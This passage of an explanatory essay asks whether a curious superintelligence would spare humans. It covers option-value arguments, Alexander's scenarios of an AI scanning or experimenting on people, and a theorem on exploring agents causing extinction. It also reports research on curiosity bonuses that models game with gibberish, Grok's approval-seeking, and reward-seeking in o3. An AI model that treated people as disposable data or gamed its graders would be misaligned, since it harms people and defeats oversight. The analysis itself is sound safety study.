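But Earth's share is still about 174,000 terawatts, some 350,000 times the average electricity use of the United States, which Musk puts at 500 gigawatts. An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would have to compare what it could learn using that energy with what it could learn from people. The energy would still be useful even if the AI already had two billion equal shares. The ratio helps people only if extra energy has become much less useful to the AI, or if the AI cares about them enough to outweigh whatever it could still gain from Earth's share.

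An AI would begin on Earth, when nearly all the factories, power stations and mines it could reach were here. Leaving people alone might therefore mean giving up a great deal in its first year, but almost nothing by its thousandth. Earth's share of materials is also larger than its share of sunlight, since it makes up about half the mass of the four inner planets.

People use resources, and they might also switch an AI off or build a rival. The more capable they are, the greater the danger. Keeping them harmless would be easier than removing them only if it took the AI little effort, and it would probably mean taking away some of their freedom.

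The resources needed to keep people alive also matter less if people can help with the AI's research, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could help for long. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on their book's website, they point out that a human and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. They think people would similarly slow down a superintelligence designing an experiment.

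### Waiting in case people turn out to matter

A stronger reason for keeping people is that their loss would be irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this kind of argument in 1974 about building on wilderness. You can still build later if you wait, but you can't get the wilderness back once you've built on it. So waiting has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value, when you expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth.

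Suppose an AI would gain 10 units of information by putting Earth to another use today, or 9 if it waits a century. During that century, it has a 10% chance of coming across a question worth 50 units that only living people can answer.

- If it has to decide today once and for all, keeping people is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, so it removes them and takes the 10.
- If it can wait and see, it expects 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 9 = 13.1 units, so it keeps them for now.

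This doesn't require people to be the most interesting thing in the universe, or even probably interesting. In the example, the AI waits if the chance of such a question is above about 2.4%. A curious AI should take the possibility seriously, because it can't know what it will be curious about in a thousand years. Someone who burned a library after reading the books that interested them would similarly be ignoring what they might want to read later.

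The argument weakens as the AI learns more. If it has thought about people for centuries and the chance of an important new question falls to 1%, waiting brings 9.4 units, so the AI prefers the 10 units from removing people at once. A good enough scan of everybody would also remove most of the reason to wait. If scans could answer the question almost as well, making the answer worth 45 units, then with a 10% chance of such a question, removing people at once would bring 10 + 0.1 × 45 = 14.5 units, which is more than waiting can bring.

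An AI that suspected its scans had missed something would have a reason to keep the original people for comparison. But it might need only a few of them, and frozen embryos would also preserve part of the option to study humans later. The argument also applies to anything else that is hard to replace, such as coral reefs or the untouched surface of the Moon, so an AI might have to weigh the loss of people against some other irreversible loss.

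In *Science* in 1977, Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris made a related argument about aliens. They suggested that an advanced civilisation might avoid full contact with Earth until humans had developed further. If it shared all its knowledge too early, humans would absorb it and stop producing the new knowledge that the visitors would value. This is a better argument for freedom than option value, because people have to develop independently to be worth watching. However, an observer that must not interfere would also do nothing to stop wars and epidemics.

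### Scans and simulations

Alexander doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study humans. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* he suggests that an AI might do better to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and use the scans mostly for crude simulations, with perhaps a few detailed ones. Once it had learned the general principles of intelligent life, it would take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

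How well this would work depends on the simulation. The AI could learn little about people from a crude one, because it wrote the rules. Alexander compares such simulations to the game SimCity, whose citizens are little more than a set of preferences about traffic. An AI interested in cities might be content with such citizens, but it couldn't learn anything about grief from them.

A complete scan would be much more useful, if one is possible. The AI could start the same person from the same moment a thousand times and change one thing each time, which nobody can do with a living human. For many questions, the AI would therefore learn more from a perfect scan than from the original person. But living people would still have the world around them, while a simulated person would need a simulated society. The AI might not notice an error in that simulation if it had nothing left to check it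 against.

Alexander says he doesn't know whether the people in detailed simulations would be conscious, and that the AI wouldn't care. If they were conscious, a curious AI could cause a great deal of suffering without harming anybody outside its computers.

### Why watching may not be enough

Even an AI that kept people alive might not leave them in peace. Suppose it notices that people who sleep badly are irritable, and thinks it equally likely that lack of sleep makes them irritable or that worry causes both. If both explanations predict the same observations in ordinary life, more watching gives it 0 bits. By keeping randomly chosen people awake, it can learn up to 1 bit. An agent that values only information would run this experiment, since the formula subtracts nothing for the people who lose sleep.

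Human scientists experiment on people too, but they need consent, and ethics committees forbid many informative studies. Those limits don't come from curiosity. Alexander imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group, or keeps people in tanks and pokes them to see what happens. He also mentions scientists who created colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, then went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

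The AI's interest might not even extend to whole people. In another of Alexander's examples, the most complex thing about humans is the way their fingerprints form, while their food culture is a boring result of a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people sludge. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might stop people from having children, since children would only make the world more complicated.

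An AI that wanted to understand free societies would need at least one to study. Captivity changes how people behave, as it does with animals, so research on captives would give misleading answers about free people. A curious AI would therefore have a real reason to leave some people free. It might still want captives for comparison, and it would have no reason to put any particular person in the free group.

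### Reserves and relics

In Musk's picture of the future, humans would live more like animals in a nature reserve than subjects in a laboratory. When Patel pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread, Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. In an earlier interview, he had used chimpanzees as a warning. Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* quotes him as saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others into "a very small habitat", which is why so few mountain gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain.

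The two remarks describe the same event. Humans first took most of the land, then protected some of what was left. People who run reserves also have motives other than curiosity, such as affection for the animals and a belief that extinction is wrong. Chimpanzees have fared worse when curiosity was the only motive. Laboratories in the United States used them for medical research for decades, and the National Institutes of Health stopped supporting this research only in 2015.

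Musk doesn't rely on curiosity alone either. He told Patel, half jokingly, that he would remind xAI's model Grok who its daddy is, and tell it, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." That is an instruction to care about people whether or not they are interesting. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the interview shows that Musk would accept a future without humans if the AIs in it were conscious and intelligent. But Musk also said he is very pro-human and wants people along for the ride.

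In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI is very unlikely to value humans as part of its own history. They add that it wouldn't help us much if it did, because the AI could preserve the record by keeping brains in something like amber or storing the positions of people's atoms in a file. In the most plausible story they know in which humans go on living after a superintelligence arises, the AI keeps such files and sells a copy to distant aliens, who run the digital humans for their own purposes. Even then, it would be debatable whether everyone had died.

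### An agent that tries everything

Exploration itself can also endanger people, even if the agent doesn't mean to experiment on them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem about agents that explore enough to do well anywhere. These agents seek an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any world that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from its current position. That last condition is weak, because an agent that has fallen into a pit only needs to do as well as any agent could from inside the pit.

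The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward for ever, which the researchers call the No Heaven Assumption. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some plan a finite number of times and given up on it. There is a possible world that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which trying the plan once more would bring maximal reward for ever.
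2. An agent that has to do well in every possible world can't ignore that one. It therefore tries every plan that a computer could specify, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring, again and again without end.
3. Suppose some plan would cause a certain event with a probability of at least ε each time, and the agent keeps getting opportunities to try it. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

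So any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities with at least a small fixed chance, ε, of causing it. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance that the event still hasn't happened is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000.

The title refers to the agent's own destruction. The agent eventually either destroys itself or reaches a state in which it can't. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it was unable to destroy itself. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he never found out whether he was missing something.

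But the theorem covers every event, including human extinction. An agent that explored this thoroughly would eventually wipe people out or lose the ability to. Some ways of losing that ability are good outcomes, such as people locking the agent up or the agent destroying itself first. But this second possibility doesn't protect people who remain within reach of an agent that keeps its powers.

The result doesn't establish how long any of this would take, and it covers agents that must do well in every computable world, which no real system has to do. It also doesn't apply directly to an agent that wants only information. It is still closely connected to curiosity, because two of the three best-known agents it covers, BayesExp and Inq, use expected information gain to decide when and how to explore. They explore less often as they learn, because there is a limit to what they can find out,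 but they never stop for good.

An agent that weighs exploration against the reward it might give up can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives nothing at first, and the agent thinks the button is equally likely to start giving 1 at some unknown time or never to give anything. At the beginning, trying the second button once has an average value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first. If the agent tries the second button again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%, and further tries have an average value below 0.46. AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, can stop exploring for this reason.

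A purely curious agent would also have a reason to avoid destroying itself, since it couldn't learn anything afterwards. But that reason doesn't protect other people. If an experiment killed people and left the agent intact, the agent would lose only what it could still have learned from them, so the question is again how much more it could learn from living people than from records of them.

Experiments with curious programs rarely show this danger, because most take place in games. An agent that falls into a pit in Montezuma's Revenge loses a life and eventually starts again. Much of the theory also assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption may have seriously misled researchers about safe exploration.

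As an alternative, they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploring to a mentor, possibly a human. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. They prove that, under certain assumptions, Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and needs the mentor's help less and less often. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing agents. It is only as safe for bystanders as the mentor's choices, and a mentor might not recognise every dangerous action.

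Mentee pursues its curiosity through a person, who can refuse to try something. Alexander similarly recommends that xAI put obedience ahead of curiosity. If Musk built an AI that follows his orders, he could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people, but an AI built only to be curious would have no reason to obey him.

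## Do today's AI systems have a drive of this kind?

Today's leading AI systems probably have no built-in drive for novelty or learning. Their developers train them to predict human writing and then to produce work that scores well, and neither step rewards them for finding things out. Some researchers add curiosity bonuses when they train language models, mostly to make them better at mathematics, and have run into a version of the noisy TV problem in which gibberish earns the bonus. Models can still act curious because they learned from people's writing. Training on many different tasks might also strengthen habits of investigation that developers didn't intend to teach.

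### How developers make a language model

In the first stage of training, a language model predicts each token in a large amount of text from the tokens before it, and training lowers its average prediction error. So the model resembles the predicting half of Schmidhuber's 1990 design. It lacks the other half, which acts to find data that is hard to predict, because it does not choose its training text.

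In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, and a grader scores the results. The grader may be a program that checks a mathematical answer or another model that judges quality. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

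Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and two of eight answers are right. Those two each get an advantage of about 1.7, and the other six each get about −0.6. A right answer gets the same advantage whether its solution is original or routine.

If all eight answers to a question are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. It learns only from questions it gets right some of the time, which is a little like a reward for learning progress. But the model doesn't choose the questions, so it gets no practice at seeking out the ones it can learn from.

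This stage may even make models explore less. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) cites evidence that the randomness of a model's choices falls sharply early in such training. The model keeps using approaches that already work and rarely tries others.

Once people start using the model, its weights normally stay fixed. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, argue that language-model agents therefore explore at random rather than out of curiosity. They would call an agent curious only if it

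- predicts how its environment will respond to its actions,
- improves those predictions from what it observes,
- chooses actions by how much it expects to learn from them, and
- keeps what it has learned after the observations have dropped out of its working text.

They add that an agent whose curiosity has no set subject must decide for itself what to investigate. Their example is an agent studying a new material. If it thinks up varied hypotheses and tests them in any order, it is exploring at random. A curious agent would work out which experiment would best distinguish between the hypotheses, run it, and use the result to plan the next.

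An agent could meet these conditions without changing its weights, since Amayuelas and colleagues allow the predictions to be kept in written hypotheses or a memory file. They also leave open whether a model can learn in the required sense just by processing its working text. Their verdict therefore covers agents as developers usually build them now, and wouldn't apply to every agent that contains a language model.

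### Bonuses for surprising answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a curiosity bonus to the second stage of training. An answer of T tokens earns

bonus = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability that the model itself gave each token. The bonus is the model's average surprise at its own answer, so an answer it would rarely give earns more than one it gives all the time.

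They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems and tested it on four sets of competition problems. The bonus raised its average score from 48.2% to 50.6%. On one competition, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. But the gain depended on what happened to the bonus later in training.

| Curiosity bonus | Average score |
|---|---|
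| None | 48.2% |
| Full strength throughout | 48.2% |
| Shrinks at a steady rate | 48.7% |
| Shrinks along a smooth curve | 49.7% |
| Strong at first, then cut abruptly | 50.6% |

A permanent bonus brought no improvement on average. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model needs to explore widely early on and then explore less. They treat curiosity as a temporary aid to getting the right answer, whereas Musk sees it as an AI's lasting goal.

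In a second version, several small networks estimated how well an answer would turn out, and the model earned a bonus where they disagreed. With 16 networks, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. Their disagreement shrank during training, so this bonus comes closer to measuring reducible uncertainty.

Dai and colleagues had first tried counting how often the model produced each kind of answer. An agent that counts exact frames of static treats every frame as new. In this case, most answers counted as familiar, because the method for grouping similar answers put most of them into the same few groups.

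Amayuelas and colleagues object that *CDE* rewards surprise at the wrong thing. A model may be unsure how to phrase an answer even if it knows everything about the subject, so its surprise at its own words reveals little about how well it understands the world. The distinction may not matter much in mathematics, because the bonus is only meant to make the model try more approaches.

A bonus for unusual sources would more closely resemble the choice among four sources in a room. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes search agents that earned 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch retrieved. The range of questions the agents could answer grew more without the bonus. However, the comparison is unreliable because a computer memory conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000.

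Researchers can also use prediction error to steer an agent away from novelty instead of towards it. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a high prediction error is a sign that an answer is unfamiliar, and the system avoids such answers because its grader may be unreliable on them.

### Gibberish as a noisy TV

Averaged over many answers, the bonus in *CDE* is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the model picks every token with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, random text would contain about 17 bits of surprise per token, compared with about 3.7 for a language model reading the Reddit stories mentioned earlier. A model that earned only this bonus would do best by producing random text. Like the agent with the remote control, it can produce unlimited noise.

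Dai and colleagues foresaw that a model might write strange, low-quality text to collect the bonus, so they capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. Suppose the cap is a third, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. Even the most surprising wrong answer then earns only −0.67, so gibberish always scores below a correct solution.

Punjwani and Goldblum ran into the problem when training a language model. They rewarded unfamiliar answers using random network distillation, applied to the model's internal activity instead of game screens. When every answer was eligible for the bonus, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by "generating novel garbage". They then gave the bonus only to correct answers.

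Other groups have settled on the same rule. *ExTra* (2026) compares each new solution with earlier ones and rewards the difference only if the solution is correct, a condition the paper calls essential. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) follows the rule too, and also limits the bonus to 20% of the highest ordinary reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that models can inflate some novelty scores with incoherent text. But it also describes an exception to the rule, a method called i-MENTOR that gives its bonus to wrong answers, presumably because the model still needs to explore those questions.

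Rewarding only correct answers doesn't remove every problem. A model could still surround a correct solution with odd text. Punjwani and Goldblum also found that adding the bonus directly made answers more varied but slightly less accurate, and that the model did worse on tests of general knowledge. The mathematics grader couldn't detect this decline in general knowledge because it checked only mathematical answers.

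To solve this, the researchers trained two copies of the model. One copy, the explorer, received the novelty bonus. They kept only its correct solutions, discarded any that were rambling or repetitive, and used the shortest one for each problem to teach the second copy, the student. A single round of this beat a standard method that ran for four times as many steps. The student, which is the copy people would use, never received the novelty bonus.

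These tests used models with at most four billion connections, and a larger model might collect the bonus in subtler ways. Still, they show that noise can dominate a language model's training, much as it held the attention of agents in mazes. This is easy to fix in mathematics because a grader can distinguish correct answers from nonsense. An AI driven only by curiosity would have no such grader, so its measure of curiosity would itself have to exclude noise.

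### Borrowing a human sense of what is interesting

Another approach is OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"), in which a language model judges which tasks are interesting. Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune proposed it in 2023 to fix a weakness of learning progress. An agent in a game can learn to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four, and make a little progress each time without learning anything important.

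OMNI first uses learning progress to find tasks that the agent has not mastered but that are not too hard for it to learn. It then gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do, and the model picks the tasks that people would find interestingly different. Agents trained this way did better than agents that followed learning progress alone. In 2024 some of the same researchers presented a successor, OMNI-EPIC, in which language models also write the code for new tasks and the worlds they take place in.

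A language model would presumably rate static as boring because people do. It might also rate human lives as very interesting, since people write a great deal about one another. Learning from people what is interesting is therefore the most promising route to the AI that Musk describes. But the language model in OMNI only advises another agent, and neither is rewarded for taking an interest in anyone.

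Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that rules out noise without asking for anyone's opinion. A system produces a series of items, and an observer tries to predict later items from earlier ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error on item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended if its output is

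- novel, meaning that for an observer who stops at item t, L(t, T) keeps rising to new heights as T increases, and
- learnable, meaning that for any given item T, L(t, T) falls as the observer sees more of the items before it.

A mathematician's papers might qualify. A student who stopped reading after the tenth paper would find the fiftieth harder to predict than the twentieth, but reading the papers in between would make the fiftieth easier to predict. Static fails both tests because, once the observer knows it is random, the error is 10,000 bits for every frame, no matter how late the frame comes or how many others the observer has seen.

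Hughes and colleagues mean a human observer, so a series of discoveries that no person could follow wouldn't count as open-ended. An AI that aimed at open-endedness in this sense would need people who could follow its discoveries. One attentive observer might be enough, however, and the definition sets no conditions on how that person lives.

Developers have also trained models to sound curious. According to the RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character*, Anthropic introduced "character training" with its Claude 3 models to give them traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Curiosity here is a way of responding that the training examples display. The process doesn't measure whether the model has learned anything from the conversation.

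### Agents with nothing to do

If language models had a hidden drive to seek information, it might show when they have no task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran each of six leading models three times, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle the agent could think, write to a memory that lasted between cycles, and send messages to a human operator, who could reply but not start a conversation.

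The 18 runs fell into three groups:

- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 studied ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which ants also leave warning scents, and looked for errors in its own code.
- In four, the agent ran experiments on itself. A Gemini agent predicted the first thing it would do in the next cycle, got it wrong, and revised its method.
- In the other seven, the agent turned to philosophy, usually about its own nature.

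All the runs of GPT-5 and o3 fell into the projects group, and all the runs of Claude Opus 4.1 fell into the philosophy group. Grok 4, made by the company that Musk founded to build a curious AI, was the only model with runs in all three groups, one in each.

The operator was the only person these agents could talk to, and some sent far more messages than others. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, Grok 4 sent 2, and o3 sent 0.7. Several agents asked the operator about the agents' own purpose or surroundings, so even a long exchange doesn't necessarily show much interest in the operator.

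The experiment provides weaker evidence of spontaneous behaviour than the paper's title suggests. The instructions told each agent that it could do what it wanted, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. An agent that obeys instructions would then explore whether or not it had a drive to. Szeider attributes the patterns mainly to training data and model design.

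The agents could also choose only between their own thoughts and the operator. Nobody seems to have given a language-model agent a choice between a stream of random text, a solvable puzzle and a person, with no task and no mention of exploration, and recorded how long it spent on each. Such a test would be cheap to run and could show whether the models' behaviour resembles any of the five kinds of curiosity.

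### Grok and the attempt to build a truth-seeker

xAI does not appear to have published a training method that rewards curiosity. When it announced Grok 4 in July 2025, it described reinforcement learning on a very large scale, using problems with checkable answers from mathematics, programming and other fields. Other leading companies use much the same recipe. It rewards getting the truth right on those problems, which is different from making the model want to find it.

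That month, Grok's account on X called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The instructions Grok received before each conversation had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI blamed a change to the code and instructions around the model, which it said had made Grok echo the posts it was answering. But Yudkowsky and Soares write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on their book's website, that Musk tried to fix Grok by rewording its instructions, failed, and complained that the problem was in the underlying model.

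Musk also said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". It sometimes answered as though it were Musk, and xAI eventually had to tell it not to look up the opinions of Musk, xAI or Grok itself on controversial questions. When a model checks its owner's opinions before answering, it is seeking approval at least as much as truth.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this happened because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. They compare training to evolution. The appetites that led our ancestors to healthy meals on the savannah lead people to biscuits now that they exist. Likewise, an AI that behaves truthfully in training could turn out to want something else once it has more options.

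A chatbot's misbehaviour after a badly chosen instruction is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want, but better evidence that developers cannot predict the effects of their instructions, which some experiments also support. Musk proposed training new versions of Grok on data without the contaminating material. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing bad examples often works surprisingly poorly when developers fine-tune a model on sample answers. The study looked at traits of Google's Gemini such as confusion about the date and willingness to blackmail people in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, while deleting the questions did not. Musk's plan concerns an earlier and much larger stage of training, where filtering might work differently.

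Training for a trait directly can be more successful. OpenAI researchers reported that rewarding a model for truthfulness and other good traits in realistic situations improved its behaviour well beyond those situations. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's open models, which also became harder to talk into playing a bad character. Results on other models were much weaker, possibly because the training data was not good enough for those models. Developers may therefore be able to make an AI broadly more curious or truthful, but this would not let them choose precisely what it finds interesting.

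### Could training produce curiosity by accident?

In many tasks, such as repairing a program or planning an experiment, an agent that tests its guesses and looks up what it doesn't know should usually do better than one that doesn't. If so, training might make this curious behaviour more common even though no grader rewards it directly.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of change with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that someone can recognise from the answer alone, it reads

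change in the average level of the trait = covariance of ω and s

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which one step of training multiplies that answer's probability. The trait spreads if answers that show it tend to gain probability.

Suppose an agent double-checks surprising results in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the odds of checking by 60/50 = 1.2, the share of attempts in which the agent checks rises to 23% after one round and 61% after ten.

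In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that didn't affect the reward became more common when it tended to appear in good answers and less common when it tended to appear in bad ones. It could not spread if no answer showed it. The equation also closely matched changes in how readily a small language model followed wrong hints from users, although the model was rewarded only for correct arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly predicts how behaviours change in reinforcement learning from how common they are beforehand and how much reward they bring. By that standard, curious behaviour starts with an advantage, because human writing is full of it.

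Variety in training might help it further. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which an AI can solve each task either with a trick that works only for that task or with a way of thinking that carries over to others. The more tasks there are, the more the AI practices the general approach, so with enough variety that approach can prevail even if it is very rare at first. Investigating before acting seems like a plausible example of such an approach.

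The model's own example, reward-seeking, is less reassuring. A reward-seeking AI works out what its grader will reward and aims for that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring what makes traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Curiosity would have to compete with such strategies or support them, for example by making the AI curious about its graders.

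It is uncertain how often reward-seeking grows during training. Apollo and OpenAI found that later versions of o3 from a single training run were more likely to do what their grader would reward when this conflicted with what users or developers wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

Any curiosity that spreads in this way would begin as a means to an end, so training should discourage watching static, or listening to people who have nothing to contribute to the task. But a habit that was useful in training could persist where it no longer serves a purpose, as the human appetite for sugar does. The AI would then have a curiosity that nobody designed, probably a set of rough rules about what is usually worth looking at. Evolution presumably favoured human curiosity because it was useful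 too, and some people in the experiment with the 50 random pictures still went back to them when there was nothing left to win.
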